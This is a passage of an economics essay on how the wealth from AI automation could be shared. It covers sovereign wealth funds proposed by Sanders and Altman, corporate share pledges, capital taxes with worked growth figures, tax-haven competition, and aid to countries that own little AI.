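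Personal shares are harder to take away quietly, since each owner has a legal claim. But someone who owns one part in 300 million of a company has no bargaining power alone. People could also sell their shares too cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers, and Trammell and Ho mention rules against selling for this reason.

Only the kill switch would replace the power to strike. If a tenth of citizens shut down their machines, production would fall by about a tenth, or by more if other factories depended on those machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that building off switches into essential equipment carries immense risks. A hostile state could trigger the switches, and a government with robot police could confiscate them. The idea is still useful because it shows how little the ordinary schemes offer people who want to refuse the government's terms,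 since cash, services and sovereign funds all leave them relying on votes.

### What people proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund from the shares of AI companies. *Tell Congress*, a MoveOn petition supporting the bill, calls it the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act and describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the public would own half of each company, and that an independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt Americans. The fund would hold about $7 trillion and start by paying out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per person.

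Paying $1,000 to some 340 million people would use up nearly the whole 5%. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the plan also envisions money for housing and other public needs, which would have to come from further returns. Nobody could live on $1,000 a year, but people would own half of the companies, so their payments would grow if AI profits did. The commission would also give them some say over what the companies do.

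Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed something much smaller. Under his plan, as Hill and Menke describe it in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, six large companies, including OpenAI, would give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or around $410 per American per year, and then the payments would stop. Hill and Menke argue for a permanent fund instead, and note that President Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have also proposed funds.

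Companies have also made promises. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", with another 2% each time the company grows 50% above a baseline, according to The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026). The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and the terms can change. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Elon Musk said he would give every child in America one share in SpaceX. Because these are gifts, the recipients have no right to vote on their size or to demand more.

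### Would a tax on capital help or hurt?

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. They think almost nothing else would stop inequality from growing without limit under full automation. Albrecht replies that until labour has lost its value, workers would end up paying much of the tax.

His argument again depends on the minimum return that savers demand. Suppose that minimum is 5% after tax, capital gets 40% of income, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. (This leaves out depreciation.) With a 50% tax on capital income, capital has to earn 10% before tax, so people stop replacing machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. The capital stock falls by about two thirds, and output and wages fall by 37%. Workers used to get 60% of the original output. They now get 38% of that original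 output in wages, and about 50% even if the government gives them all the tax revenue.

Albrecht adds that a global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad but not from spending it instead of saving it. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages.

It is much weaker once people have no wages to lose. Suppose machines do all the work and earn 20% a year, owners reinvest 90% of their after-tax income, and everyone else spends the tax revenue. If total income starts at 100, everyone else would receive the following.

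| Tax on capital income | Yearly growth | Payments at the start | Payments after 20 years | Payments after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 16.2% | 10 | 201 | about 82,000 |
| 25% | 13.5% | 25 | 315 | about 50,000 |
| 50% | 9% | 50 | 280 | about 8,800 |

Any of these taxes is better for people without capital than no tax. But a high rate would leave their grandchildren much poorer than a lower rate would, because less saving means slower growth. Trammell and Patel accept this loss and expect it to be larger than it is today, because growth in rich countries now depends mainly on technology.

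They also consider taxes that would do less damage. A flat tax on spending, shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but a few people could still end up owning all the capital. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't slow growth either, because owners can't make less land or move it abroad. Such a tax couldn't do much to limit inequality, because owners of natural resources receive only 5% of world income. But after hundredfold growth, a fifth of that 5% would be enough to pay everyone today's average income, unless land had also become far more expensive. Preventing poverty may therefore require a much milder tax than preventing a permanent gap between owners and everyone else.

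Owners could also move their money. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital in around a decade. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled workforce nearby, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters or space.

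Large countries can force tax havens to cooperate today because the havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but call this hope tenuous.

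### What about countries that own little AI?

The American proposals would pay Americans. Malaysia has data centres but no leading AI company. In November 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government was studying an AI wealth fund inspired by Sanders's idea. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that the government had not said who would pay for it or who would qualify. Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign investors. Google, for example, agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply, around 1% of its $15 billion investment there, and to train 1,000 Malaysians in AI.

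A country could ask for more if companies needed its land, electricity or minerals, but the companies might then build elsewhere. It could also buy foreign AI shares, as Norway's fund does, but few poor countries could afford enough of them. To match Norway's fund per person, India would need about $570 trillion, more than all the private wealth in the world.

That leaves gifts. Laine calculated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gifts could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take 16 years if wealth doubled every year, and nearly four centuries at 3% annual growth.

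Governments gave about $212 billion in foreign aid in 2024, or 0.33% of the main donors' national income. If the donors' income rose a hundredfold and they gave the same fraction, people in the rest of the world would get roughly $3,000 a year each. That would end the most extreme poverty, but the donors could afford far more, and recipients would have no vote in the countries that decided whether to continue the aid. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes within a few months.
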